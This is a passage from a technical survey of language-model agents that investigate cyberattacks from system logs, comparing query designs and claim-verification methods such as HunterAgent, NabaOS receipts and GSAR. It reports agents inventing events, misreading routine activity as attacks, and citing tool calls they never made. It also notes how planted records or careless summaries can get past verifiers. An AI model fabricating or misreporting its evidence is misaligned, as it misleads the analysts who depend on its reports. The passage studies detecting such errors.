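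The older agent could look up the table structure whenever a query failed, and its prompt prohibited speculation, but neither helped it decide which record to look for next. Because Li and colleagues studied only failures, their results can't show how often free-form SQL fails. The results suggest, however, that writing valid syntax wasn't the main obstacle.

Ready-made queries avoid many of these errors, but they find only what their designers thought to look for. In a second test by Cadet and colleagues, on an attack against a Windows network, the two best models identified 25 of 26 attack steps from the results of nine fixed queries. They missed the remaining step because one query's filter didn't cover it. As a compromise, ProvSEEK and SherAgent have the model fill in the blanks in prepared queries.

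### ProvSEEK's separate lookups

ProvSEEK inserts the label from the planner's command into a prepared query for that type of artifact. The model never writes SQL, so a request for the file domains.py can't turn into a search of every table or a command to delete something.

Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu use separate queries for processes, files and network addresses because each has its own identifying fields. A process has a command or a path, a file has a path, and a connection has an IP address and a port, which identifies the service the traffic is for. Separate queries also prevent mix-ups between files and processes, since "python.exe" can refer to either a program file on disk or a running process. A single search over all names would mix records of someone installing Python with records of what a Python script did later, and an agent that confused the two could follow the wrong chain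 of events.

ProvSEEK searches for files and processes by full path and by base name, the last part of the path. File searches can try the base name with or without its extension. Suppose a threat report lists C:\Users\Public\domains.py, but on this machine the attacker put the file in C:\Temp. Searching by base name finds the file even though the full path doesn't match. Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu say searching by base name also helps when attackers rename files, which is true if only the extension changes. In e6, however, notes.md became domains.py. No form of one name matches the other, so the agent needs the rename record to connect them.

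For network connections, ProvSEEK first searches for the exact address and port, such as 198.51.100.20:443. If it finds no match, it searches for the address alone. The broader search picks up an attacker who uses the same server through a different port, but it can also return harmless traffic, since one address may host many unrelated services.

ProvSEEK then merges records that have the same source, relation and destination, and attaches a count. If backup.exe read Revit.zip 400 times, the model receives one row instead of 400. But backward tracing depends on when each event happened. Suppose aria2c.exe wrote Revit.zip at 14:02 and again at 15:00, and the merged row kept only the later time. A search for whatever wrote the archive before 7z.exe read it at 14:05 would then miss the download. ANCHOR, Zheng and colleagues' investigation system, merges records in the same way but keeps the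 time range as well as the count, which would show that the first write came before the read.

Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu did not test these lookups separately, so it's unclear how often searching by base name or bare address finds evidence that an exact match misses.

### Searching for mentions instead of connections

SherAgent leaves more to the model. Its logs are in three databases, for process, file and network activity, and its prompt contains SQL templates for searching them. The model identifies the entity to look for and the relevant kind of activity, then fills in the conditions, such as a name and a time limit. The templates omit irrelevant fields, such as the date the centre installed its monitoring software.

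The same type of event can call for different searches. If a process reads a confidential file and sends it out, the agent should find out where the process came from. If an unpacking program reads an archive, the agent should find out where the archive came from. A fixed rule for "read" events would get one of these wrong, so SherAgent has the model decide from the context.

The order of the results also depends on the search. For processes and network activity, SherAgent lists the events closest in time first, because events in quick succession are more likely to be related. For files, it lists the earliest record first, because that record is most likely to show the file's origin.

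The biggest difference from backward tracing is in what the queries ask for. Tracing asks which events connect to an entity. In the example, suppose the log is a table with one row per event, in which "actor" holds the acting entity and "object" the entity acted on. For e6, the object field contains the text "notes.md to domains.py". A search for anything connected to python.exe before the alert would look like this:

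```sql
SELECT event, time, actor, relation, object
FROM log
WHERE time < '14:07:41'
  AND (actor = 'python.exe' OR object = 'python.exe');
```

This query ignores the direction of influence, so it can match more than strict tracing would. It still returns no rows, because no record connects python.exe to its script.

Li and colleagues replace such searches with what they call existence-based queries, which ask whether any record mentions a given thing. The model reads the command line in e7, "python.exe domains.py", and picks out the file name:

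```sql
SELECT event, time, actor, relation, object
FROM log
WHERE time < '14:07:41'
  AND object LIKE '%domains.py%'
ORDER BY time;
```

The percent signs match any text before or after the name. The query returns e6, in which cmd.exe renamed notes.md to domains.py. The query doesn't include python.exe, so the missing connection no longer matters.

The same approach works for other kinds of gap. Li and colleagues distinguish missing relationships, missing entities and missing attributes, and give two examples of each.

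| Missing information | Example | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | No record shows python.exe running a renamed script | The script's earlier name |
| Relationship | Explorer.exe copied Tmp.zip from a shared folder, but no record shows it reading the original | Tmp.zip |
| Entity | A command line mentions the archive KMS8_V3.1.zip, but the archive has no records of its own | Files on drive E: |
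| Entity | The log has garbled a process name and kept only its ID number and hash | The ID number and hash |
| Attribute | A file came from a USB drive, but the field for the drive type is empty | Files on drive E: |
| Attribute | Two records of the Windows installer msiexec.exe have different identifiers and look unrelated | The folder Ldsetup |

These searches vary a lot in precision. Searching for a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, is precise because two records with the same hash almost certainly concern the same program. A search for "E:" can return every recorded file on the drive.

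### Widening a search that finds nothing

When a file search returns nothing useful, SherAgent broadens it, first by dropping the extension and then by searching for the parent folder. If that also fails, it abandons the branch and tries another.

Suppose the example log lacked e3 and e4, the two records of 7z.exe unpacking the archive, but gave the full path of notes.md as Downloads\Revit\notes.md. After finding the rename, the agent would look for the origin of notes.md.

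| Step | Search condition | Records before the rename |
|---|---|---|
| File name | `object LIKE '%notes.md%'` | None |
| Without the extension | `object LIKE '%notes%'` | None |
| Parent folder | `object LIKE '%Revit%'` | e2 and e5 |

The last search succeeds because unpacking programs often create a folder with the same name as the archive, so searching for the folder name also finds Revit.zip. In record e2, aria2c.exe writes that archive. The model has to discard e5, the backup, as irrelevant.

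In the real investigation, SherAgent found that Explorer.exe had created the markdown file, but it found no record of the unpacking. Dropping the extension from the search didn't help. Searching for the parent folder, Revit, returned both the archive and the record of the download tool creating it.

Li and colleagues tested SherAgent on 125 real alerts with gaps in the log. It retrieved the missing evidence in 93.9% of the cases with missing relationships, 78.3% of those with missing entities and 88.9% of those with missing attributes. Missing entities were the hardest, probably because they can leave the agent without a usable name to search for. Even in those cases, an average of 83.7% of SherAgent's queries per case were useful, compared with 25.3% for the older agent.

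Better retrieval also led to more correct answers. In three runs over the 125 cases, SherAgent identified the attacker's point of entry in 113, 113 and 110 cases, and the older agent did so in 65, 67 and 74. The two earlier anomaly-detection tools did worse, although Li and colleagues scored them more leniently. OCR-APT solved 26 cases, and ATLAS, which can follow a link in either direction, solved 9.

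Li and colleagues put cases without enough evidence in a separate group, so these rates apply only to gaps that someone could bridge. The 125 cases don't show how often a broken chain in an ordinary log can be repaired. They also came from the centre whose failures had shaped the templates, so a search for the parent folder might work less well at an organisation with different software and naming habits.

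### What a name match is worth

A name match is weaker evidence than a recorded link. A record of python.exe reading domains.py would identify the process, the file and the time, while the match between e7 and e6 shows only that both contain the same name. That is enough for an uncommon name, but much less convincing for config.json or setup.exe, which many programs use. Each step that widens the search weakens the evidence further, and results from a search for the parent folder may not contain the file's name.

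File records are also especially noisy to search. Zheng and colleagues had ANCHOR learn which processes normally start each other and which normally use the network, but they didn't attempt the same for file access because paths vary too much and programs constantly create temporary files and program-specific names. ANCHOR instead relies on a list of known high-risk file operations.

Li and colleagues found that noise in the query results caused 33.8% of SherAgent's wrong results, and they attribute this noise to the way SQL matches text. Only 0.8% came from a gap that the widening rules didn't cover. Most of the others involved records that the centre had already deleted. So among the errors that better queries could have prevented, far more came from retrieving too much than from retrieving too little. SherAgent has instructions for an empty result but no dependable way to narrow a search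 that returns too much. In one case, results from a folder of temporary JSON files hid the archive it needed.

Loose matching can reveal repeated attacks that strict tracing can miss. While investigating a malicious file called Passenger.exe, SherAgent also found records of a second copy, which someone had downloaded and run earlier, apparently without triggering an alert. The earlier download had no recorded connection to the current alert, so a backward trace would not have found it. A response team that knew only about the later copy might have left the original entry point open.

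The ranking of results can also mislead the agent. In another case, an alert about a program called DownloadSDKServer.exe led back to several Edge browser processes, and the log didn't show which one was responsible. SherAgent chose the one closest in time. Examining the candidates in order of time is sensible, but that order doesn't establish which one caused the alert. Li and colleagues counted the result as incorrect because the evidence didn't support the choice.

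## How claims are checked against the stored records

An agent can retrieve the right rows and still report something they don't contain. For instance, after reading e4 and e6, it might report that cmd.exe created notes.md, although e4 names 7z.exe. A record check, which papers also call grounding or verification, tests whether an entity or event the agent reports matches a stored record. Some checks look only for the entity, while others look for the whole event, including who acted, on what and when. Fixed software or another language model can make the comparison, and the choice affects how many invented claims go undetected.

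### ProvSEEK's grounding function

ProvSEEK checks each action's result by matching it to events in the log. Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu write this step as a function, Verify: (aₜ, L) → Lₜ, where L is the whole log.

When a threat report mentions a file such as domains.py, ProvSEEK at first treats it only as a candidate. The Artifact Lookup tool searches the log for a file of that name and must return edges, each with its identifier, its event type and the labels of the entities it joins. A second tool looks up the node's identifier to confirm the type of operation, and a third builds links such as "process to file". If no row matches, the candidate has no identifier, and ProvSEEK doesn't show it to the analyst. The row must also be of the right type, so a file can't be mistaken for a running process.

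Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu conclude that the agent can't invent a process or file without a matching row. This is fair for single artifacts, but the checking function takes tool outputs as its input, and the summary agent writes its sentences afterwards. The safety agent, which helps to review those sentences, is also a language model. The sentence "backup.exe read Revit.zip as part of the attack" would pass every lookup because both nodes and the edge between them are real, even if the read wasn't part of the attack. The ProvSEEK experiments measured lead extraction from threat reports, performance with different models and attack detection, but none isolated the check, so they don't show how many inventions it stops.

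Any such check depends on stable identifiers. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026) creates them by hashing the device ID, database name, file path, table name and row number, so that software can trace an item in the model's output back to one source row. According to *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a citation label such as "in-3" identifies an input only if the investigator can link it to a particular record, and a lucky guess doesn't count.

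Showing that the agent read a record before making a claim isn't enough either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) separates evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that only influenced it. In the example log, e5 might prompt an agent to look more closely at Revit.zip, but it isn't evidence of where the archive came from. A transcript of the agent's searches would list e5 whether it supported the claim or only prompted a closer look.

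### How HunterAgent accepts or refuses a step

ProvSEEK assumes that nobody has tampered with the log. *HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) is for cases in which the attacker has erased records or falsified the parent of a process. It starts with an alert and a second suspicious event, with no recorded path between them, and has to fill in the missing steps. This task is narrower than SherAgent's, because SherAgent has to find the far end of the path itself.

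For each step, software retrieves up to eight small patterns of known attacker behaviour, such as a command shell that starts PowerShell, which then opens a network connection. The pattern fixes the type of the next entity. A language model fills in descriptive details such as the program's path or command line, but it may not supply an identifier, such as the process ID 5120. A fixed program, the verifier, has to take the identifier from a surviving record.

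The verifier accepts a proposed step e as physically grounded only if two conditions hold:

C_hard(e) = SchemaValid(e) ∧ FlowDep(e, T)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and T is the set of surviving records from sources that the attacker did not alter, such as network flow logs or Windows event traces. SchemaValid requires the step to be well formed. A port number must lie between 0 and 65,535, for instance, and a file path must suit the operating system. The software discards any step that fails this test. FlowDep requires at least one surviving record o to match the step:

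FlowDep(e, T) = Φ(e, o₁) ∨ Φ(e, o₂) ∨ …

Here ∨ means "or", and Φ is a test that depends on the type of entity.

| Entity | Identifier | Condition for a match (Φ) |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Process ID, thread ID, start time, host | Same program and user, start times within a tolerance, and a consistent chain of parent processes |
| File | Inode and volume | The path leads to the recorded inode, on the same host |
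| Network connection | 5-tuple: source address and port, destination address and port, protocol | Same 5-tuple, with times within a tolerance |
| Registry key (a Windows setting) | Key path | Same key path, with times within a tolerance |

An inode is the file system's internal number for a file, and it stays the same when someone renames the file. If the example log stored inodes, e4 and e6 would have the same one, and the verifier could identify notes.md and domains.py as the same file without comparing names. Matching processes requires the extra condition on their parents because a busy computer starts many processes at almost the same time. Zhao and colleagues set the time tolerances based on benign activity.

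The verifier treats unobserved fields as wildcards. If only the port and protocol of a connection are known, any connection with the same port and protocol at about the right time will match. When several records match, the verifier picks the one closest in meaning to the proposed step, so a step can pass the check and still be attached to the wrong record.

HunterAgent puts edges that match a stored record in a verified layer of its output and the rest in an inferred layer, as "investigative leads". Each lead comes with the pattern it was based on and a score for how far it departs from normal timing and known attacker behaviour. HunterAgent also limits how much unverified material a path may contain.

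In one case, an attacker broke into an Nginx web server, planted code in the Windows process svchost.exe and wiped the security log. A tool-using agent without the verifier reported that Nginx had injected the code into svchost.exe directly, which the operating system doesn't allow. HunterAgent proposed a path through the command shell bash and then PowerShell. A surviving Windows trace confirmed the PowerShell step, while the bash step remained a lead for an analyst to check.

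### Four claims about the example log

The table shows a strict version of the check applied to four claims about the seven events. The acting entity, relation, target and time must all match.

| Claim | Are the entities in the log? | Is there a matching event? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7z.exe wrote notes.md at 14:05:03 | Yes | e4 | Verified |
| aria2c.exe wrote loader.dll at 14:02:40 | Not loader.dll | No | Unverified |
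| The notes.md written at 14:05:03 was the source of the Revit.zip written at 14:02:38 | Yes | e4 and e2, in the wrong order | Rejected |
| python.exe read domains.py at 14:07:40 | Yes | No | Unverified |

A check that looks only for entities would catch the claim about loader.dll but accept the other three. Looking up events one at a time would also accept the reversed claim, because both writes happened and only the link between them is wrong. HunterAgent catches this error by requiring every cause to come before its effect. Its time tolerances wouldn't catch it, because they measure the gap between two times and ignore which came first. Among steps without a matching record, the software removes any whose effect precedes its cause by assigning it an infinite cost.

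The claims about loader.dll and domains.py get the same result, although the first is invented and the second is very probably true. HunterAgent ranks such claims instead of deleting them. A download tool writing a program library is a familiar pattern, so loader.dll could rank high enough to reach the analyst as a lead. This is still an improvement, because the agent no longer presents the file as fact. But the label helps only if the analyst reads it and anyone who copies the finding into an incident report keeps it.

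The claim about python.exe also shows a weakness in the file condition as Zhao and colleagues print it. The condition tests whether the file exists on the right host, but not which process acted or what type of action it took. If the verifier's search window reached back 14 seconds to e6, the rename would show that domains.py existed, and the formula would accept a read that no record contains. The window depends on typical delays in benign activity, so it might well be too short to reach e6. Even so, a verifier should match the action as well as the file before it marks an edge "verified".

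### What the fixed verifier adds

Zhao and colleagues tested HunterAgent, using GPT-4o, on three public datasets (DARPA's E3 and OpTC, and one from the designers of ATLAS) and on their own dataset of 40 attacks, which two red teams carried out on a network of 28 virtual machines. By default, 30% of the targeted log records were missing. Software removed or altered records in the public datasets, and the red teams did so on the virtual machines. For each test, the researchers excluded attacks of the same family from the pattern library and the calibration data. Splitting the data at random instead raised the score on their own dataset by 6.3 points.

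They counted a path as hallucinated if it contained at least one impossible step, such as an effect before its cause or an unprivileged program injecting code into a protected one. They also measured the share of reported edges that belonged to the attack and the share of attack edges that each system found. The table gives the range across the four datasets.

| System | Paths with an impossible step | Reported edges that were correct | Attack edges found |
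|---|---|---|---|
| SLEUTH, which traces by fixed rules | 0% | 99% | 19–31% |
| Tool-using agent without the verifier | 56–62% | 46–49% | 78–81% |
| HunterAgent with self-review | 25–29% | 64–68% | 75–78% |
| HunterAgent with the fixed verifier | 6–7% | 90–92% | 79–83% |

SLEUTH invents nothing but stops at the first gap. The tool-using agent gets past the gaps, but more than half of its paths include something that can't have happened. Its six search tools matched the verifier's tests, so it could have looked up a process, file or connection before reporting it. But the agent decided when to check, while HunterAgent's software checks every time.

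The self-review version is the most informative comparison because it differs least from HunterAgent. It keeps the attack patterns and the test for well-formed steps, and replaces only the record match with a single pass in which the model criticises its own proposal. The tool-using agent differs from HunterAgent in almost every part of its design. On average, impossible steps appeared in about 60% of the tool-using agent's paths, 27% with self-review and 7% with the fixed verifier. Well over half of the total improvement therefore came with changes other than the record match, such as making the model work from typed patterns. The record match removed about three quarters of the remaining paths with impossible steps, and the system found slightly more of the attack than it did with self-review.

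That last improvement should not all be credited to matching records. When Zhao and colleagues removed the timing cost on the OpTC data, the share of correct edges fell from 90.4% to 58.6%, mainly because steps appeared in the wrong order. A step that passes FlowDep adds no cost to a path. If the self-review version treats approved steps the same way, steps that the model wrongly approves also avoid the timing cost, which would explain some of the verifier's advantage. A single pass is also a weak form of self-review, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. A newer model, or a separate reviewer with access to the log, might narrow the gap.

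The measure of impossible steps favours HunterAgent because, like HunterAgent's verifier, it forbids steps that go backwards in time or involve entities of the wrong type. To address this, Zhao and colleagues had two security analysts relabel a sample without knowing which system had produced each path, and a senior analyst settled disagreements. They compared these labels with the automatic ones using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.79 on E3, 0.83 on OpTC and 0.86 on their own data. They give no figure for ATLAS.

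This is a good answer to the worry that the rules flag things an analyst would accept. It doesn't show that the remaining paths are true, because a step can be possible without having happened. The share of correct edges is better evidence on that, and it also improved by about 25 points over self-review. But on E3, that result depends on which third-party labels the researchers used. Zhao and colleagues call the verified layer of output "court-admissible physical evidence", but their results don't separate the two layers, so their tables don't give its error rate.

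To imitate an attacker who falsifies timestamps, the published procedure shifts every event by 1 to 60 minutes. But the scoring counts an edge as correct only if its time is within one second of the labelled time. It isn't clear how HunterAgent could score about as well on these attacks as on the others, unless it recovered the true times from another source.

HunterAgent's F1 score, which combines the share of reported edges that are correct with the share of attack edges found, is 26.7 points higher than the tool-using agent's and 17.1 points higher than that of the detector KAIROS. The abstract gives these leads, but the conclusion gives 28.4 and 19.0, so the paper's tables are a more reliable source than its summaries. The drop in hallucinated paths reported in the abstract, "from 61.5% to 6.4%", applies only to the researchers' own dataset.

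Zhao and colleagues also tested HunterAgent with a simple search rule in place of the language model, keeping the verifier. On their own data, it then found 48.6% of the attack edges instead of 82.7%, while the share of correct edges fell only from 91.3% to 82.1%. The model is therefore most useful for proposing steps to look for. They conclude that the verifier, not the quality of the model, makes the output sound, but their comparison of models only partly supports this. A weaker model makes more bad proposals, and some of these pass the verifier. On OpTC, 7.0% of paths had an impossible step with GPT-4o, compared with 11.9% with the weaker Llama 3 70B.

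The verifier also made investigations cheaper and faster. HunterAgent cost $0.19 and took 43 seconds per case, compared with $0.62 and 185 seconds for the tool-using agent, largely because software did lookups that would otherwise have needed a model call. However, an attacker who can plant a matching record can make the verifier accept a false step.

### Signed receipts for tool calls

HunterAgent checks steps in an attack, but an agent can also misreport its own work, for example by citing a search it never ran. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) addresses this with NabaOS, in which the software that runs each tool also writes a receipt. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and selected facts from the output. The software signs it with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge a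 receipt for a call that didn't happen.

The model tags each claim in its answer with a receipt number and labels it as a direct result, an inference or a report that nothing was found. The software then compares the answer with the receipt. If the model claimed that a search for domains.py had returned five records but the receipt showed one, the software would flag the mismatch.

Basu tested this on 1,200 invented agent answers with a planted error and 600 without one. The answers were about everyday tasks such as searching email, not security logs.

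| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
| Citation of a web page the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

NabaOS raised false alarms on 4% of the clean answers and added about 12 milliseconds per response. It missed 5.8% of made-up tool calls. Looking up a receipt number is exact, so these misses probably occurred because claims are hard to extract from ordinary text. Detecting an inference presented as a result is harder, because it depends partly on the model tagging its own claim accurately.

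Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula doesn't include that number or the selected facts. It does include a hash of the full output, so a verifier that kept the output could recalculate the number and the facts from it.

A claim can have a valid receipt and still be false. Basu lists wrong data from the tool, misleading paraphrases and faulty reasoning among the errors that receipts can't catch. In the example log, a search for the process that started python.exe returns nothing, and a receipt would confirm that result. If the agent then wrote "no process started python.exe", the receipt would support the claim even though some process must have started it.

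*A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026) shows that confirming records are intact is not enough to support a finding. The test covered 240 recorded runs of communicating agents, half of which contained the incident the verifier was meant to find. An integrity check alone confirmed that all 240 records were intact but gave no verdict on any of them. A version that read the records without the relationships between them returned "inconclusive" every time. Only the full verifier, which used both the records and their relationships, separated the 120 runs with an incident from the 120 without one.

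### Language models as judges

Fixed checks need exact values to compare. They can confirm that cmd.exe renamed notes.md at 14:07:26, but no log field can confirm that the attacker did this to disguise a script. Some systems therefore use a language model to check claims like the second.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a system built to grade the work of AI agents, which checks claims differently depending on their type. Each claim comes with a pointer to its source, which software retrieves. If the software can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim and gives the reason. For an exact claim, such as a stored value, the software compares the claim with the source. An interpretive claim goes to a separate model call that receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence it. A further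 step then checks whether the accepted claims are enough to support the verdict.

SAURON was tested on 637 pairs of personal-assistant tasks, where one version in each pair had a planted failure and the other was clean. It detected 97% of the failures and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Rival graders did worse even when they received the full record of the agent's actions. These results don't show how well SAURON would work on provenance logs, where the cited passage may be a single row that means little without the rows around it. But the division of labour would suit provenance logs well, because most of an attack account consists of exact names and times.

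Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, uses a language model for all claims. GSAR is a scoring method for agents that investigate technical incidents. The judge sorts the claims in a report into four classes: grounded (G), ungrounded (U), contradicted (X) and complementary (K), the last for claims that add a different but compatible explanation. Each claim also gets a weight for its type of evidence, so a direct tool result counts for more than an inference. If W is the total weight of a class, the score is

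S = (W(G) + W(K)) / (W(G) + W(U) + ρ·W(X) + W(K))

where ρ, the penalty for contradictions, lies between 0 and 1. With the default thresholds, a report that scores at least 0.80 goes out unchanged. A score from 0.65 up to 0.80 leads to a rewrite of the summary, and a lower score leads to a new investigation plan. The middle option saves money when the evidence is good and the text is careless.

When ρ is below 1, the formula penalises a contradicted claim less than an unsupported one. Suppose a report has four claims of equal weight, three of them grounded, and ρ is 0.5, as in Kamelhar's tests. If the fourth claim merely lacks support, S is 3/4, or 0.75, and GSAR rewrites the summary. If the records contradict the fourth claim, S is 3/3.5, or 0.86, and the report goes out. Kamelhar correctly shows that ρ = 0.5 is stricter than leaving contradictions out of the score, but an investigator would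 want a contradicted claim to lower the score more than an unsupported one does.

The judge also misses many contradictions. On 200 claims from FEVER, a set of statements to check against Wikipedia, GSAR put between 6% and 31% of the false claims in the "contradicted" class, depending on the judge and the set-up. RAGAS, a simpler method that also uses a language model, gave low scores to 63% of the false claims, and a classifier trained on FEVER gave low scores to all of them. Kamelhar replies that the comparison is unfair because GSAR puts many false claims in the "ungrounded" class instead. This is partly reasonable, since both classes lower the score.

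In a second, more worrying test, Kamelhar had a model write summaries that deliberately went beyond the evidence, and had another model grade 50 of them for faithfulness. The average grade was about 1.5 out of 5. GSAR's scores did not rise with the grades and may have fallen (rank correlation −0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.02). With the same grader, the correlation on single claims was 0.53. One reason for the poor result on summaries is that GSAR's judge often accepted statements such as "the passages do not mention X" as grounded, which raised the scores of summaries that also contained fabrications. Such a judge can assess claims that no fixed check can, but these results give little reason to let its score decide whether an incident report is sent.

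Both methods depend on what the records contain. *CyberClear* (2026) describes an agent system that tests reconstructed attack steps by rerunning them in a real environment. This can show that a step would work, but not that the attacker took it.

### Quotations and instructions

A simpler approach is to make the model quote its evidence. *Holmes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with an agent that investigates denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic. (*Holmes* is unrelated to HOLMES, an attack detector from 2019.) Software condenses the captured traffic into an "Evidence Pack" of statistics and readable fragments. The prompt requires each item of key evidence in the report to include at least one exact string from that pack.

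Software could enforce this rule with a plain text search, which would catch any made-up quotation. In the published design, however, the rule is only an instruction in the prompt, which the model may not follow. The automatic validation that Chen and colleagues describe checks the report's format and fields and sends the report back to the model if they are wrong, but it doesn't compare the quotations with the pack. An analyst can do that afterwards.

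In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) show how unreliable such instructions can be. They gave Gemini, Llama and Qwen models the same evidence from two Android phones and the same reporting requirements, then split the six resulting reports into 612 claims and compared each with the reviewed evidence. The evidence did not support 163 of the claims and contradicted four more. On the first phone, all three models reported all 27 expected facts, yet Gemini gave valid citations in 168 of the 189 places that required one, Qwen in 145 of 189 and Llama in none of 135. A mechanical check would have rejected all of Llama's citations, even though its report included all the expected facts.

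The second phone was a stress test in which the rules allowed no reportable findings. The models still made 65 claims about it, 38 of them unsupported. Real investigations rarely have such a strict rule, so that proportion is a poor guide to ordinary reports. But the test shows that a model may keep producing findings when the correct report would contain none.

A model can quote the records accurately and still misinterpret them. Chen and colleagues list ten incidents from a 15-minute test of a small model, OpenPangu 7B, which identified six of the attacks correctly. In two of the four errors, it gave a general category instead of the specific attack. In another, it reported a SYN flood, an attack that uses requests to open new connections, with a confidence of 0.95. But the Evidence Pack showed that about 97.7% of the traffic was ACK packets, which acknowledge data on an existing connection.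 A text search would have found the 97.7% figure in the pack but missed the misinterpretation. The model's average confidence was 0.92 for the four wrong answers and 0.87 for the six right ones.

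## Real events given the wrong meaning

A record check can confirm that an event happened, but not what it meant. An agent that wrote "backup.exe stole the archive" could cite event e5, in which backup.exe reads Revit.zip. But theft would mean the archive left the computer and reached someone with no right to it, and e5 shows neither.

| Claim | What the log contains | What would support the claim |
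|---|---|---|
| backup.exe read Revit.zip at 14:06:00 | e5 | e5 is enough |
| The read was a routine backup | e5, but no earlier history | Records of backup.exe reading similar files on other days |
| backup.exe sent the archive to the attacker | e5, but no connection from backup.exe | A later connection from backup.exe to an address linked to the attack |

The name backup.exe doesn't show whether the activity was part of an attack, because attackers give malware harmless-sounding names and also misuse backup software that the victim installed. An analyst would want to know what the program normally does on this computer, and seven records covering less than six minutes can't show that.

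In such cases, language models tend to assume an attack. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on 51 sets of log records, 15 of which contained only ordinary activity. The models had to judge alerts and look for data theft, movement to other machines, and ways for an attacker to keep access. Several models were good at spotting data theft, but on the other tasks they often reported ordinary activity as an attack.

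Judging by the models' explanations, unusual names and large numbers of events caused many of these false alarms. Both are weak evidence of an attack, since installers create oddly named files and backup programs read thousands of files a night. When the models correctly identified an attack, their explanations were mostly accurate. On several tasks, smaller models did as well as larger ones or better, so a bigger model may not solve the problem.

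### How OCR-APT writes its reports

*OCR-APT* (Aly, Mansour and Youssef, October 2025) starts with an anomaly detector that learns from logs of ordinary activity. For each process, file or connection, the detector calculates what share of the events are reads, writes and so on, and how long the entity stays idle between them. It ignores names and addresses because attackers can easily change them. A graph model combines these figures with those of neighbouring entities and represents each entity as a point in space. For each type of entity, the model learns a sphere that encloses most of the normal points. An entity counts as anomalous if its point falls outside the sphere for its type.

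In OCR-APT, software takes the 15 most anomalous entities of each type and follows their events one step in each direction. It keeps only the paths that lead to other anomalous entities, so an ordinary entity remains only if it connects two anomalous ones. It then scores each resulting subgraph by adding up its entities' anomaly scores, and drops any that score below 10.

The rest go to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which builds the report in steps:

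1. Software turns each subgraph into a list of sentences in order of time.
2. The model lists the indicators of compromise, and software deletes any that don't appear in the sentences.
3. The model writes a report on each subgraph using the remaining indicators.
4. For each of eight attack stages, the model picks the three most important indicators from every report. Software filters these too, and the model merges the reports into one.
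5. A second model picks the most important address, process and file in the merged report. Software retrieves the anomalous events around them, and the first model adds what it learns from these.

When Aly and colleagues asked for the whole report in a single prompt, the model invented files such as malicious.exe and vulnerable_service.exe. They write that their staged design "fully mitigates" the hallucinations they saw with the single prompt. That is plausible for invented names, which a text search catches easily, but the filter doesn't check what the report says about a real name.

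Some of the prompts encourage wrong interpretations. They define indicators to include processes with a "moderate to high likelihood of exploitation", which could describe almost any standard system program. The request for three indicators per stage includes no instruction for stages that never happened.

One sample report lists libc.so.6, a library that nearly every Linux program loads, as an indicator because exploiting it "can lead to privilege escalation". That is true on any Linux machine, so it isn't evidence of an attack. Another report suggests that traffic to 239.255.255.250 may be a command-and-control channel, which an attacker uses to send instructions to a hijacked machine. Computers routinely use this address to look for printers and other devices on the local network.

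### What OCR-APT's scores leave out

Across six hosts in DARPA data, OCR-APT's reports included 42 of 57 known indicators and 28 of 37 attack stages. On CADETS, they included 11 of 16 indicators and 5 of 6 stages. These scores measure how much of the attack the reports covered, but they don't count false claims. A report that listed all eight stages for every host would get a perfect stage score. On the TRACE host, OCR-APT was credited with all four attack stages, but the sample report also lists lateral movement and data exfiltration, which are not among the four.

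The detector may also pass on a lot of harmless activity, which the language model would then have to recognise as harmless. Aly and colleagues report near-perfect detection on CADETS, but their labels mark about 12,800 nodes as malicious, far more than Jiang and colleagues labelled by hand. Ghosh, Klair and colleagues (2026) tested the same detector on THEIA with stricter labels in *An End-to-End Framework for Functionality-Embedded Provenance Graph Construction and Threat Interpretation*. On average, it gave an attack node a higher anomaly score than an ordinary node 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It still ranked at least one node from each attack highly.

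Zheng and colleagues, who built the rival system ANCHOR, examined the reports that Aly and colleagues had released for the E3 data. They found that the CADETS reports described routine work on a FreeBSD server as part of an attack.

| Activity in the log | Usual purpose | Description in OCR-APT's reports |
|---|---|---|
| vmstat | Shows memory and processor use | Reconnaissance and collection of system information |
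| lsof | Lists open files | Reconnaissance, collection and possible exfiltration |
| devctl | Reports changes to devices | Reconnaissance and command and control |
| 410.pkg-audit | Checks installed software for known security flaws | Reconnaissance and possible removal of traces |
| 411.pkg-backup | Backs up the record of installed software | Fileless execution, privilege escalation and persistence |

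All five names are in the log, so the filter did not remove them. The interpretations are plausible, since an intruder might well run vmstat or lsof to learn about a machine. But the model lacked the information that this server runs these tools routinely.

Zheng and colleagues also checked whether each known indicator appeared under the right attack stage. On CADETS, only 3 of 16 did. This is compatible with Aly and colleagues' count of five stages out of six, because a report can be right that the attacker used a command-and-control channel but wrong about the program or address.

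### ANCHOR's baseline of normal activity

ANCHOR, from September 2026, gives the model a store of what is normal on the monitored system and a memory of the case so far, neither of which OCR-APT's model had.

Like OCR-APT, ANCHOR starts with a detector, which learns to predict the type of each event from ordinary logs. Some types are harder to predict than others, even when nothing is wrong. ANCHOR therefore sets a separate threshold for each type of event r in each 15-minute window W:

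τ(W, r) = μ(W, r) + k · σ(W, r)

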